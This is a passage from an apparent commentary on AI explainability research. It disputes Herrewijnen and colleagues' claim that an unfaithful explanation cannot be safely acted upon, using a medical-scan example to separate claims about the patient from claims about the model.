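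Herrewijnen and colleagues largely accept this. They describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." Their proposal therefore still depends on the measurements they consider unsuitable, because someone has to establish that an explanation is faithful before anyone acts on it.

I think that sentence is too strong and their case is better without it. If a model's argument for a diagnosis is that a scan shows fluid, a doctor can look at the scan. The argument is useful if the fluid is there, whatever led the model to its answer. But a developer who wants to know whether the model relied on the patient's age can't find out from the scan, because the explanation is then a claim about the model, not the patient.
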